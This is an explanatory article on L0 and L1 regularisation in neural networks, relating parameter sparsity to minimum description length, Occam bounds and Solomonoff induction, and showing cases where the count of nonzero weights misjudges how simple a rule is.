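# L0 and L1 regularisation: do sparse neural networks learn rules instead of memorising?

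## What are L0 and L1 regularisation, and how does a rule differ from memorised cases?

L0 and L1 regularisation are two ways of training a neural network so that it uses only a few of its parts. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Most of them are weights, which set how strongly one unit of the network affects another. Training starts from random values and changes them in small steps to lower the training loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct answers on a set of examples. A regulariser, or penalty, is a term added to that loss that is larger for some parameter values than for others, regardless of how well they fit the examples.

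With a penalty in place, training lowers the sum

training loss + λ × penalty

where λ (lambda) is a number that the experimenter picks to set the penalty's strength. In the L0 version, which Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, applied to networks, the penalty is the number of parameters that differ from zero. The usual name for this count is the L0 norm, though it is not a norm in the strict sense: doubling every parameter would double a true norm, and it leaves the count where it was. The L1 norm is the sum of the parameters' absolute values. The L2 penalty, also known as weight decay, is the sum of their squares. For parameters w₁, w₂ and so on:

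- L0 = the number of positions i where wᵢ ≠ 0
- L1 = Σ |wᵢ|
- L2 = Σ wᵢ²

### The three penalties on four parameters

A network with four parameters set to (3, 0, −0.5, 0) has two nonzero parameters, so its L0 is 2. Its L1 is 3 + 0.5 = 3.5, and its L2 is 9 + 0.25 = 9.25. Small changes in the parameters affect the three penalties differently.

| Parameters | L0 | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, −0.5, 0) | 2 | 3.5 | 9.25 |
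| (2.9, 0, −0.5, 0) | 2 | 3.4 | 8.66 |
| (3, 0, −0.4, 0) | 2 | 3.4 | 9.16 |
| (3, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 3 | 9 |

The L0 count stays at 2 until one of the two nonzero parameters, 3 and −0.5, reaches exactly zero, when it drops to 1. Under L1, moving either parameter 0.1 closer to zero lowers the penalty by 0.1, whatever its size. This constant pull brings small parameters to exactly zero, but it also reduces the 3, which may have been the right value. This side effect is called shrinkage, and the L0 penalty does not have it. Under L2, the same change lowers the penalty by 0.59 for the 3 but only 0.09 for the −0.5. The pull weakens as a parameter nears zero, so weight decay produces many small parameters but few that are exactly zero.

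Suppose λ is 0.1. Deleting the −0.5 weight then lowers the total as long as the training loss rises by less than 0.1 under L0, 0.05 under L1 or 0.025 under L2. Weigend, Rumelhart and Huberman, in *Generalization by Weight-Elimination with Application to Forecasting*, found that the penalty has no effect if λ is too small and drives every weight to zero if λ is too large, and that a value that suits an easy problem may be too large for a hard one. Statisticians have long used L0 penalties with particular values of λ to choose between models. The Akaike and Bayesian information criteria are two standard examples.

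L1 is useful because L0, the number of nonzero parameters, is hard to minimise. Training works by following slopes, and the L0 penalty is flat except where it jumps. Trying every pattern of zeros quickly becomes impractical, since four parameters have 16 patterns and d parameters have 2^d. The L1 norm has a slope everywhere except at zero, and penalising it still produces exact zeros.

A network has parameter sparsity if few of its parameters are nonzero, and feature sparsity if it depends on few of its inputs. It can have either one without the other.

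### A table and a counter

These penalties are meant to leave a network with too few nonzero parameters to store its examples, so that it has to learn the rule that produced them. Louizos and colleagues describe sparsification as a way to penalise memorisation.

Strings of n a's followed by n b's (ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on) illustrate the difference. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) compares penalties on this task, among others. The network reads a string one symbol at a time and gives a probability for each possible next symbol. While it is reading a's, it can't be certain when they will stop. After the first b, the rest of the string is certain, because it ends when there are as many b's as a's.

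A table can predict these strings by storing an entry for each length in the training data. The entry for three a's is "two more b's after the first, then stop". A counter can also predict them by going up by one for every a and down by one for every b, with the string ending when it returns to zero. If the training strings run from n = 1 to n = 10, both methods get every b and every ending right. At n = 11 the table has no entry, so its output is arbitrary, while the counter still works there and at n = 1,000. The table also needs a new entry for each new length, whereas the counter stays the same size, so a penalty on size should favour the counter once there are enough lengths to store.

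The table can even have the lower training loss. Suppose the source of the strings tosses a fair coin after each a to decide whether another follows, so that the string with n a's has probability 1/2ⁿ, and suppose the training set is four strings with n = 1, 1, 2 and 3. The loss on each string, in bits, is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. A model with the true rule has a total loss of 1 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 7 bits. A table that copies the frequencies in the sample (one half, one quarter, one quarter) has a total loss of 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 6 bits. The table's loss is lower because it has fitted chance frequencies in the sample, which is overfitting. It gives probability zero to aaaabbbb, so its loss on that string is infinite, but minimising the training loss alone would still pick it.

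Real networks usually fall somewhere between memorising cases and learning the exact rule. Abudy and colleagues point out that trained networks often learn approximations even when their architecture could represent the exact rule. For instance, a network might count reliably up to some length and then gradually lose accuracy.

### Tests from the same source and from a different one

Researchers check whether a network has learned the rule by testing it on cases that were not in the training set. These cases come from the same source as the training data in an in-distribution test, and from a different source in an out-of-distribution test. The same network can score very differently on the two tests.

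The coin-toss source produces a string longer than n = 10 once in 1,024 draws on average. A table covering lengths 1 to 10 would handle about 99.9% of new strings, so an in-distribution test would barely distinguish the table from the counter. On a test made only of lengths 11 to 20, the counter would handle every string correctly and the table would fail on all of them.

Classical learning theory covers the in-distribution case, where training cases and new cases are drawn independently from the same source. Its guarantees no longer apply when the source changes. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, describe the theory in terms of training error, the share of training cases a model gets wrong, and true risk, its probability of error on a new case from the same source. The generalisation gap is the difference between the two.

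A network can also fail out of distribution without memorising cases. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) gives the example of a network trained to separate photos of cats from photos of dogs, where the top-left pixel of every training photo happens to be red. A network that recognises cats would fit these data, but so would one that recognises cats when the pixel is red and swaps the two labels when it is any other colour. The two networks would give opposite labels to a photo whose top-left pixel is yellow. The second network has learned a rule rather than stored cases, but the rule is wrong. The paper notes that the two are almost equally easy to represent in a neural network, so counting parameters might hardly distinguish them. Counting the inputs that matter would, because the faulty rule depends on an extra pixel.

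### What zero training error leaves open

The table in the string example is a thought experiment, but large networks do have the capacity to act like one. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, took CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and replaced the label of every training image with a random one. No rule links the images to such labels, so a network can fit them only by storing them. Zhang and colleagues then trained several standard networks on the true labels and on the random ones. Without weight decay or any artificial enlargement of the data, the accuracies in percent were these:

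| Network | True labels, training | True labels, test | Random labels, training | Random labels, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (1.65 million parameters) | 100 | 85.75 | 100 | 9.78 |
| AlexNet (1.39 million) | 100 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three-layer perceptron (1.74 million) | 100 | 52.39 | 100 | 10.48 |

Guessing among ten classes gives 10%. The same Inception network, trained by the same procedure, reached a perfect training score on both the true and the random labels, but it learned to classify new photos only from the true ones. Zero training error is therefore no evidence that a network has learned a rule. The difficulty of training did not distinguish the two cases either, since fitting the random labels took longer only by a small constant factor. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with only 2n + d parameters can reproduce any labelling of n examples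 with d inputs each. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, with 3,072 colour values each, that is 103,072 parameters, far fewer than any network in the table has.

When they randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted the whole training set, and test error climbed steadily towards chance as the share of random labels grew. So one network can learn a partial rule and also memorise exceptions. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) studied how this mixture forms. They defined memorisation as whatever networks do when trained on noise, and compared that with training on real data. They trained networks from 100 different random starts for a single pass through the data. Many real images were consistently classified correctly or consistently misclassified, which suggests that the networks had picked up patterns shared by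 the easy ones. With images of pure noise, the differences between images were about what chance would give. The paper concluded that networks learn simple patterns first and memorise later.

These experiments are less clear about whether a regulariser can stop memorisation. Inception fitted the random labels perfectly even with weight decay, while AlexNet with weight decay failed to fit them. On the true labels, weight decay raised Inception's test accuracy only from 85.75% to 86.03%. Arpit and colleagues got better results with dropout, which switches off random units during training. With careful tuning, it hindered the fitting of noise without reducing accuracy on real data. Neither group tested a penalty on the number of parameters.

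### Early history

That penalty is older than either experiment. In 1987 David Rumelhart proposed adding penalty terms to the training loss, on the hypothesis that the simplest robust network that accounts for the data will on average generalise best. In 1988 Hanson and Pratt tried two such terms in *Comparing Biases for Minimal Network Construction with Back-Propagation* and got networks with fewer working units, though as many as 75% of their runs on a parity problem failed to converge. Around 1990 Weigend and colleagues published weight elimination, whose penalty on a weight w, in its simplest form, is w²/(1 + w²). This is close to 1 for a large weight and close to 0 for a small one, so the sum is a soft count (1.1 for the four parameters above, where the true count is 2). Pruning instead trains a network first and sets parameters to zero afterwards. In *Optimal Brain Damage*, Le Cun,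 Denker and Solla estimated how much the loss would rise if they deleted each parameter of a digit-reading network, removed about 1,500 of its 2,578, and after retraining saw almost no change on test data. They called the number of nonzero parameters a "time-honored (albeit inexact)" measure of complexity. Hassibi and Stork (1992) improved the estimate in *Second order derivatives for network pruning* and reported that pruning in some cases made it possible to extract rules from the network. In 1993 Hinton and van Camp, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, penalised the information in the weights instead of their number, so that a weight that need not be precise adds little to the penalty. They showed that ordinary weight decay is a crude version of the same idea. As Musat (2026) recounts in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*,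 penalties on the size of the weights then became more common in practice than attempts to reduce their number.

### Two questions

The table and the counter suggest that having few nonzero parameters favours the rule over the stored cases. Barth and von Petersenn (2025) offer a theoretical reason in *Efficient compression of neural networks and datasets*. They treat the number of nonzero parameters as a computable stand-in for description length, which is the number of bits needed to describe a model and then describe the data using that model. Sterkenburg and colleagues are sceptical of arguments of this kind. Classical theory proves that learning from a simple class of models keeps the generalisation gap small. Recent explanations of deep learning rely instead on the simplicity of the individual model that training finds, and Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that no theorem links that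 simplicity to good prediction.

The L1 penalty can favour a solution with more nonzero parameters than the L0 penalty would. For example, the parameter values (1, 1, 1) have an L0 norm of 3 and an L1 norm of 3, while (5, 0, 0) has an L0 norm of 1 and an L1 norm of 5. If both fit the data equally well, the L0 penalty favours (5, 0, 0) and the L1 penalty favours (1, 1, 1).

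## Why penalise the number of nonzero parameters?

The case for counting parameters comes from data compression. Suppose Alice has 1,000 examples with their labels, and Bob has the same examples without the labels. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as she can. She could send all 1,000 labels, or she could send a small network that predicts them, plus corrections for its mistakes. If the message with the network is shorter, the network has probably found a pattern in the labels, because no scheme can shorten random labels on average.

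### The two-part code

Alice's message consists of the bits that describe the network and the bits that give the labels to someone who already has the network. Its total length is

L(θ) − log₂ Q(labels | inputs, θ)

where θ (theta) stands for the network's parameters, L(θ) is the length of their description, and Q is the probability that the network gives to the correct labels. Choosing the θ with the smallest total is the minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978.

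The logarithm comes from how long the strings in a code have to be. A code represents each possible outcome by a string of zeros and ones, and no string may be the beginning of another, or Bob couldn't tell where one ends. This makes short strings scarce. If one outcome gets the string 0, all the others have to start with 1. The best code gives an outcome of probability p a string of about −log₂ p bits. A label therefore takes 1 bit if the network gives it probability 1/2, 3 bits if the probability is 1/8, and about 0.015 bits if it is 0.99.

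Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that this length equals the cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss for networks that output probabilities. Ordinary training therefore minimises the bits for the data but leaves out the bits for the network. A penalty equal to L(θ) adds them. In the example of the four strings, the table had a training loss of 6 bits and the true rule had 7. With the penalty, the true rule has the lower total if the table's frequencies take at least two more bits to state than "toss a fair coin".

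### From code length to L0

To describe the network, Alice could give short strings to common weight values and long strings to rare ones. But Bob would then need to know which values are common, and that information takes bits too. Barth and von Petersenn end this regress with a code that needs no further explanation. They round every weight to a value on a finite grid (this is called quantisation) and treat all the grid values as equally likely. With 256 grid values, each weight takes 8 bits. Alice doesn't need to send the values of weights that are zero, so at b bits per weight the total becomes

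b × L0 − log₂ Q(labels | inputs, θ)

This is the L0-penalised loss, with the training loss in bits and λ equal to b. If the loss is an average over m examples, as it usually is, λ is b/m, so the same code implies a weaker penalty on a larger training set.

Bob also needs to know which weights are nonzero. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (Zhou, Veitch and colleagues, 2018) describes a compressed network with three lists: the positions of the nonzero weights, a codebook of their distinct values, and each nonzero weight's index into the codebook.

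Other codes may be shorter still. The limit is the Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a given object. Barth and von Petersenn show that the smallest two-part total over all computable models equals the Kolmogorov complexity of the data, up to a constant. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity, so any practical code gives only an upper bound. The parameter count can be a loose bound, for instance when a short program could print the weights.

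### A network with 20 nonzero weights

If a network has 10,000 possible weights and 20 are nonzero, storing the nonzero values at 8 bits each takes 160 bits. Identifying one weight among 10,000 takes 13.3 bits, so listing 20 positions takes 266. The order of the list doesn't matter, and ignoring it saves 61 bits, which leaves about 205. The network therefore takes about 365 bits in total.

This assumes that Bob knows in advance to expect 20 weights. If he doesn't, the description must mark its own end. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) gives a standard trick for this, which lengthens a description of L bits to L + 2 log₂ L + 1 bits, or 383 bits here. A codebook of 16 shared values would cut each weight to 4 bits, but listing the values would take 128 bits, so it would shorten the description only if there were more than 32 nonzero weights.

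Now suppose that the 1,000 labels are random, with two equally likely values. They take 1,000 bits to describe, and a network that fits them has to contain those bits in some form. There are about 2³⁶⁵ networks with 20 nonzero weights and 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to label the examples, so at most about one labelling in 2⁶³⁵ can be reproduced by a 20-weight network. If Alice finds such a network for her labels, chance is not a credible explanation. A network with 59 nonzero weights takes about 990 bits to describe and one with 60 takes about 1,005, so the break-even point is near 60. Past that point there are at least as many networks as labellings, and a perfect fit is no longer evidence of a rule.

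By the same arithmetic, a penalty on the count discourages storing individual cases. Going from 20 nonzero weights to 21 adds about 17 bits to the description of the network. If the new weight only fixes one label that the network had put at 50:50, it saves 1 bit, so the total gets longer. If it belongs to a rule that affects all 1,000 examples, it can make up for the 17 bits by saving 0.017 bits on each. Storing an exception can still shorten the total when the network is confidently wrong about it, since a label with a predicted probability of one in a million takes 20 bits to encode.

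### From few bits to few errors

A short description also limits the number of errors on new data. The argument goes back to a 1987 paper by Blumer and colleagues called *Occam's Razor*, and it takes three steps:

1. Before seeing any data, fix a code. At most 2^L networks have a description of exactly L bits.
2. Suppose that one of these networks has a true risk above ε. The probability that it gets m independent training examples all right is below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).
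3. The probability that any such bad network on the list gets all m right is then at most 2^L × e^(−εm). Set this equal to a small number δ and solve for ε.

The result is the Occam bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network on the list that fits all the training examples has an error on new examples of at most

(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

For δ = 0.05 and the code above, the bound comes out as follows.

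| Nonzero weights | Bits for values | Bits for positions | Total bits | Error bound, m = 1,000 | Error bound, m = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 160 | 205 | 365 | 0.26 | 0.026 |
| 40 | 320 | 372 | 692 | 0.48 | 0.048 |
| 60 | 480 | 525 | 1,005 | 0.70 | 0.070 |
| 10,000 | 80,000 | 0 | 80,000 | above 1 | above 1 |

An error bound of 0.70 is useless for binary labels, since random guessing gives an error of 0.5. The dense network needs about 111,000 examples before its bound drops below 0.5, and the 20-weight network needs 512. These bounds are upper limits on the error, so a dense network may still predict well when its bound is above 0.5.

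When the network gets some training examples wrong, a weaker version of the bound applies. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) gives it as the training error plus √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m). For the 365-bit network, the added term is 0.36 at m = 1,000 and 0.11 at m = 10,000. Wilson emphasises that such bounds are easy to apply, since one can train a network by any method, measure its training error, and use the size of the compressed file as L. The networks in the random-label experiments of Zhang and colleagues were able to fit noise, but this ability would loosen the bound only when they used it. Storing 50,000 random labels with ten classes takes about 166,000 bits, whereas a network trained on the true labels may have a much shorter description.

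Zhou and colleagues used this approach to get the first non-trivial error guarantee for networks on ImageNet, a large image-classification task. They compressed trained networks and then accounted for how little small changes to the weights matter. They also proved a partial converse, that a training method that tends to overfit can't on average produce networks that compress below a certain size.

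The Occam bound holds for any code fixed before seeing the data, and it gives the same guarantee to whichever networks have short strings under that code. Its proof doesn't use simplicity in the everyday sense, so the theorem is compatible with the view of Sterkenburg and colleagues that simplicity as such doesn't guarantee good prediction. A code based on the parameter count is useful if the rules that generate real data tend to need few parameters.

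### Code lengths as prior probabilities

The two-part code also has a Bayesian reading. Any code corresponds to a prior, an assignment of probabilities to networks before seeing the data, in which a network with a description of L bits has probability 2^(−L). In the other direction, as *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) notes, a network with prior probability P takes log₂(1/P) bits under the best code for that prior. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a network after seeing the data is proportional to

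2^(−L(θ)) × Q(labels | inputs, θ)

Taking −log₂ of this gives the two-part total, so the network with the shortest total description is the most probable. In the example, a 21st nonzero weight divides the prior probability by about 122,000, so it is worth adding only if it makes the data at least that many times more probable.

But Bayesians needn't pick a single network. Ray Solomonoff's method from the 1960s averages the predictions of all the models, weighting each by its probability given the data so far. When the data arrive one symbol at a time, the error at each step can be measured as the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities. Solomonoff proved that if the true source is among the models and has prior weight w, the expected total error over an infinite sequence is at most ln(1/w). For a 365-bit source, this bound is 253. Because the total is finite,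 the expected error per step must go to zero. The bound is smaller for sources with shorter descriptions.

The guarantee for choosing one best model is much weaker. *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction* (Poland and Hutter, 2005) proves a bound of 21/w for this case, in which it includes a neural network trained with a suitable regulariser. For the 365-bit source, 21/w is about 10¹¹¹. The error still goes to zero eventually, but the bound is too large to give a useful idea of when.

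Poland and Hutter show with small examples that the gap is real. In one, there are 1,024 equally probable models of a sequence of ones and zeros. One model, the true one, predicts ones forever, and each of the others predicts a switch to zeros at a different step. At each of the first 1,023 steps, one surviving model predicts a switch right then, and it is exactly as probable as the true model. A learner that compares the best single explanation of "one comes next" with the best single explanation of "zero comes next" therefore gives even odds at each of these steps, and its errors sum to about 512. The average over all surviving models mostly predicts a one, and its errors sum to less than 7. In other cases a large total error matters less. The total is also large in their coin-tossing example, but only because the error declines slowly from an already small value.

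### How large the penalty has to be

Barth and von Petersenn note that Solomonoff's theorem still applies if the parameter count replaces the exact description length, with a prior proportional to 2^(−L0). But a penalty of one bit per nonzero weight is far too small for the theorem to be of much use. Each of the 10,000 weights has 255 possible nonzero values, so there are 2.55 million networks with one nonzero weight and only one with none. Halving the prior for each extra weight doesn't come close to offsetting this, so almost all the probability goes to dense networks, with about 9,900 nonzero weights on average. The bound for a 20-weight source is then about 48,600. With a penalty of log₂(2,550,000), or 21.3 bits, per nonzero weight, the bound is 296, close to the 253 of the exact code.

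The Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC) use lower penalties. In bits per parameter, AIC's is 1.44 and BIC's is ½ log₂ m, which is 5.0 for 1,000 examples and 6.6 for 10,000. Neither includes the bits needed to specify which parameters are nonzero. That's reasonable for comparing a handful of models, but less so for searching through 10,000 weights. In an ordinary regression, the best of 10,000 useless variables will cut the data bits by about 11 by chance, which is enough to justify including it under AIC or BIC but not under a 17-bit penalty. A similar term for the search appears in theorems about feature sparsity. Aaronson and colleagues show that the number of examples needed to learn a rule that depends on k out of n inputs includes a term proportional to k log n, for finding out which k inputs matter.

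### What the theorems assume

All of this requires the process that generates the labels to be simple. If it takes 80,000 bits to describe, 1,000 examples won't be enough to determine it, and a strong penalty will only force the network into a bad approximation.

Solomonoff's theorem and the bound for the single best model also require the true source to be among the models. Zhu and Srebro (2025), in *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification*, studied what happens when it isn't. They considered a short rule that predicts the labels well but not perfectly. The two-part code assumes the rule's mistakes are evenly spread noise, but they needn't be, and choosing the shortest total description can then overfit even with unlimited data. If the short rule is wrong 10% of the time, the chosen model's error can settle at 28% in the worst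 case, even when the rule takes fewer than four bits to describe.

Their remedy is to multiply the bits for the model by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of examples. For a 365-bit rule and 10,000 examples, a factor of about 5 minimises their bound, which would make each nonzero weight count for more than 90 bits instead of roughly 18. But a factor that grows in proportion to the number of examples is too large and can raise the error to 50%. So even in theory, the plain description length doesn't determine λ, and experimenters have good reason to tune it.

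The guarantees also cover only new data from the same source as the training data. For the network that swaps cats and dogs when the top-left pixel isn't red, the Occam bound limits the error on photos where that pixel is red, but not on other photos.

### Solutions that are only nearly the shortest

Solomonoff-style guarantees for a single model assume that the learner finds the shortest description. Minimising an L0-penalised loss is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general, and real training has to accept an approximate solution. In *Prediction Under Imperfect Compression*, Li, Teng and colleagues (2026) worked out how much longer than the shortest a description can be while still giving a guarantee. Like Zhu and Srebro, they multiply the bits for the model by a factor, but they assume that the true source is among the models.

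If the factor is at least 1 and the learner's total is always within a fixed number of bits of the best one, the summed prediction error stays finite. But the bound on this error grows quickly as that number of bits increases, doubling with each extra bit when the factor is 1.

If the factor on the model's description length is below 1, a model that memorises the data can score better than the true one. For 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, the true model takes a few bits to describe and leaves 1,000 bits for the data, while a model that stores the whole sequence takes about 1,000 bits and leaves none. With a factor of 0.9, the stored sequence counts as only about 900 bits, so it scores better than the true model. The memorising model then predicts the next toss with certainty and is wrong half the time, however long the sequence gets. Li and colleagues proved that for any factor below 1, some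 learners within a fixed slack of the optimum have infinite total error for this reason.

A learner that accepts any model whose total number of bits is within a fixed percentage of the lowest can keep a wrong model forever, however small the percentage. For example, a model that gives heads a 55% probability needs only about 0.7% more bits to encode fair coin tosses than the true model does, so a learner with a 1% tolerance may never reject it.

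These are worst cases, and a real training procedure may choose better among its near-optimal solutions. But the theorems don't show that training a neural network keeps the gap within a fixed number of bits as the data grow. The Occam bound is more robust here because it applies to any network that training produces, optimal or not.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, tried to measure the description length of networks as training actually produces them. In their scheme, Alice sends Bob the labels in blocks, without ever sending the parameters. After each block, they both train identical copies of the network on everything sent so far, and Alice codes the next block using that network's predictions. The regret is the total number of bits sent minus the bits that the final network would need for the same labels. Yang and colleagues proved that, on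 average, the regret is at least the description length of the final parameters, under a code adapted to the parameters that this training procedure tends to produce. The proof requires a network that fits its training labels almost perfectly without storing them so exactly that they could be recovered from the weights.

They also derive a bound on test error from the regret, but it is too loose to be useful because it never rules out a test error of 100%. The bound includes the number of bits needed to state which examples went into the training set, and 2,000 examples can be split into 1,000 for training and 1,000 for testing in about 2¹⁹⁹⁴ ways. Suppose a classifier is right on one half of the examples and wrong on the other. A random split has a 1 in 2¹⁹⁹⁴ chance of putting exactly the half that the classifier gets right into the training set, and the bound excludes only events rarer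 than that.

Regret, which reflects how much a network had to learn from its labels, had a correlation of 0.92 with the generalisation gap across 540 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. An earlier estimate of the information stored in the weights had a correlation of 0.08. This supports description length as a measure of complexity. Because regret does not count weights, the result does not show that the number of nonzero weights is a good proxy for description length.

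## When does the parameter count misjudge how simple a rule is?

The number of nonzero parameters tracks a network's description length only if each parameter takes about the same number of bits to state and the network has no shorter description than a list of those parameters. One parameter with enough digits can store any amount of data, so a network with very few nonzero parameters may still be a lookup table. A rule that fits in one line can also need thousands of nonzero weights.

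### Labels hidden in the digits of an angle

Aaronson and colleagues describe a classifier that can store any number of labels in a single angle. It multiplies two inputs by two weights, adds the products and applies a square wave g to the sum, where g(x) is 1 when the whole-number part of x is odd and 0 when it is even. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, so the weights can be written as cos θ and sin θ for a single angle θ.

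At the points (2, 0), (4, 0), (8, 0) and so on, the second input is zero, so the output at the i-th point, (2ⁱ, 0), is g(2ⁱ cos θ). The rule produces the labels y₁, y₂, …, yₘ when θ is the angle whose cosine is 0.y₁y₂…yₘ in binary. Multiplying by 2ⁱ moves the binary point i places to the right, which puts yᵢ directly in front of it. The whole-number part is then odd exactly when its last digit, yᵢ, is 1, so g returns yᵢ.

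For the labels 1, 0, 1, the cosine is 0.101 in binary, which is 0.625 in decimal, and the angle is about 51.3 degrees. The three points give 1.25, 2.5 and 5. Their whole-number parts are 1, 2 and 5, which are odd, even and odd, matching the labels.

The same method can fit 1,000 random labels, using a cosine with 1,000 binary digits. Whatever the labels are, the L0 penalty is at most 2, L1 is at most 1.42 and L2 is exactly 1. Learning theorists measure the capacity of a class of classifiers by its VC-dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. The square wave alone has a VC-dimension of 0, because it is one fixed function. Adding an adjustable angle makes it infinite.

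The description length does increase, because the 1,000 digits of the cosine are the 1,000 labels. The trick also stops working once the weights have limited precision. If each weight can take only 256 values, two weights have 65,536 possible combinations, so the classifier can store at most 16 labels.

The example also needs an unusual function, a square wave that switches between 0 and 1 infinitely often. Most networks use simpler functions such as the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Aaronson and colleagues point out that a network of fixed size built from ReLUs has a finite VC-dimension even if its weights have unlimited precision. But they also cite a known construction that has an infinite VC-dimension despite using smooth, steadily increasing functions and just two units in the first layer.

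### A corpus in one weight

Abudy and colleagues raise the same objection to sparsity in general, noting that a network could in principle store a whole corpus as a bit string in one weight. A recurrent network, which applies the same weights at every step, could read the string back by doubling the number, outputting the digit in front of the binary point and keeping the fractional part for the next step. Penalising large weights doesn't prevent this, since a small number can have as many digits as a large one.

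Their own penalty counts the bits in each weight's sign, numerator and denominator when the weight is written as a fraction. The weight 0.1 is 1/10, and its numerator and denominator take 5 bits in total. The weight 0.02234 is 1117/50,000, and its numerator and denominator take 27. L0 penalises the two weights equally, and L1 penalises 0.1 over four times as much, even though 0.1 is simpler.

Real networks usually store each weight in 32 bits or fewer, so the parameter count can understate the number of bits in the weights' values only by a constant factor. Storing a text of a million characters, at 8 bits each, would take at least 250,000 such weights.

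That factor still varies, because some weights need many digits and others hardly any. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, extend the two-part code to networks in which many different parameter settings compute nearly the same function. A function that occupies a large volume of parameter space takes few bits to specify, because a rough description of the weights is enough. They prove that the excess length of their code grows like a "learning coefficient" times the logarithm of the number of examples. This coefficient is half the number of parameters if every parameter matters separately, which gives the BIC penalty, and smaller if some parameters are redundant.

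They tested the idea on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They measured how far they could compress each model before its loss rose by a set amount, and compared this with estimates of the learning coefficient. Models with larger coefficients were generally harder to compress. When they compressed the models by rounding the weights, the relationship was linear over much of training. A model's parameter count doesn't change during training, so it could not have predicted any of this variation.

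### Simple rules with many nonzero weights

The count can also be much too high for a simple rule. For example, a layer might take 1,000 inputs in a row and output the 999 differences between neighbouring inputs. The layer's full matrix has 999,000 entries, of which 1,998 are nonzero (a 1 and a −1 for each output). At 8 bits per value, storing the nonzero values takes about 16,000 bits, and storing their positions takes about another 20,800. A codebook would reduce the bits needed for the values but not for the positions.

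Yet the rule is only two numbers and an instruction to slide them along the input. This is a convolution, and a network designed for it stores only those numbers, in 16 bits. The Occam bound guarantees an error below 10% after about 255,000 examples with the 36,800-bit description, and after about 140 with the 16-bit one, provided that the sliding is part of the design from the start.

The parameter count can also make a rule look too complex when a weight matrix has low rank. Suppose that each of 1,000 outputs is the average of the same 1,000 inputs. Connecting every input directly to every output takes a million nonzero weights, all equal to 0.001. But the network could instead compute the average once, in a single middle unit, and copy it to every output, which takes 2,000 weights. So the same function can have an L0 of 1,000,000 or 2,000, depending on how the network is laid out. The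 smaller network is possible because the full matrix has rank 1. More generally, a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of rank r splits into two matrices with 2,000r entries in total, even if no two entries of the original are equal.

The count also depends on how the inputs are expressed. For example, a rule that depends only on the sign of the first of 100 inputs has one weight of 1 and 99 weights of 0. Rotating the inputs makes each new input a mixture of the old ones, and with a suitable rotation the same rule has 100 weights of 0.1. L0 rises from 1 to 100 and L1 from 1 to 10, while L2 stays at 1. Aaronson and colleagues note that the first layer of a modern network often mixes its inputs in this way, so a rule that is sparse in the original inputs can look dense in deeper layers.

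Their alternative is to count directions instead of inputs. A "subspace junta" is a rule that depends on only k weighted sums of the inputs, and k stays the same under any rotation. But learning such a rule takes more data. Their bound on the number of examples has a term proportional to n, in place of the k log n term for choosing among the given inputs. They show that this is unavoidable even for k = 1. Learning with the parameter count therefore takes fewer examples only because it assumes that the inputs as given are the meaningful ones.

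### What it costs to store a program in a transformer

Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, worked out how these problems affect description length in a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. They built one that simulates a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads its program from a tape. Extra tokens placed before the input hold the program, one bit per token. The rest of the weights form a fixed-size interpreter, and each layer carries out one step of the computation.

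An ideal code would describe this network in about |z| bits, where |z| is the length of the program. Whether a code gets there depends on three features. Quantisation limits the stored weights to a few values, here −1 and 1. An adaptive prefix includes only as many extra tokens as the program needs. Weight sharing uses the same weights in every layer. With room for S tokens and T steps, and leaving out a constant for the interpreter, the bounds are:

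| Quantisation | Adaptive prefix | Weight sharing | Bits to describe the network, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | \|z\| + log S |
| no | yes | yes | a multiple of \|z\|, plus log S |
| no | no | yes | a multiple of S |
| no | no | no | a multiple of S plus a multiple of T |

For a 1,000-bit program with room for a million tokens, the best code needs about 1,020 bits plus the constant. Without quantisation, each program bit takes more than one bit to encode. Without the adaptive prefix, the code includes bits for all million tokens, even if the program doesn't use them. Without weight sharing, the code includes a separate copy of the interpreter for every step, so a short program that runs for a long time looks complex.

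Shaw and colleagues also considered storing the program in the network's MLP weights, the fully connected part of each layer, which holds most of a conventional transformer's parameters. In their construction, the width of the matrices grows in proportion to the program's length |z|, so the number of entries, and with it the bound, grows in proportion to |z|². For a 1,000-bit program, the bound is on the order of a million bits. The matrices are very regular, but splitting them into low-rank factors doesn't help, because their rank also grows with the program's length.

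These are upper bounds for particular constructions, and a cleverer construction could give a smaller bound. Musat found a construction that also keeps the program in the MLP weights but needs far fewer nonzero entries.

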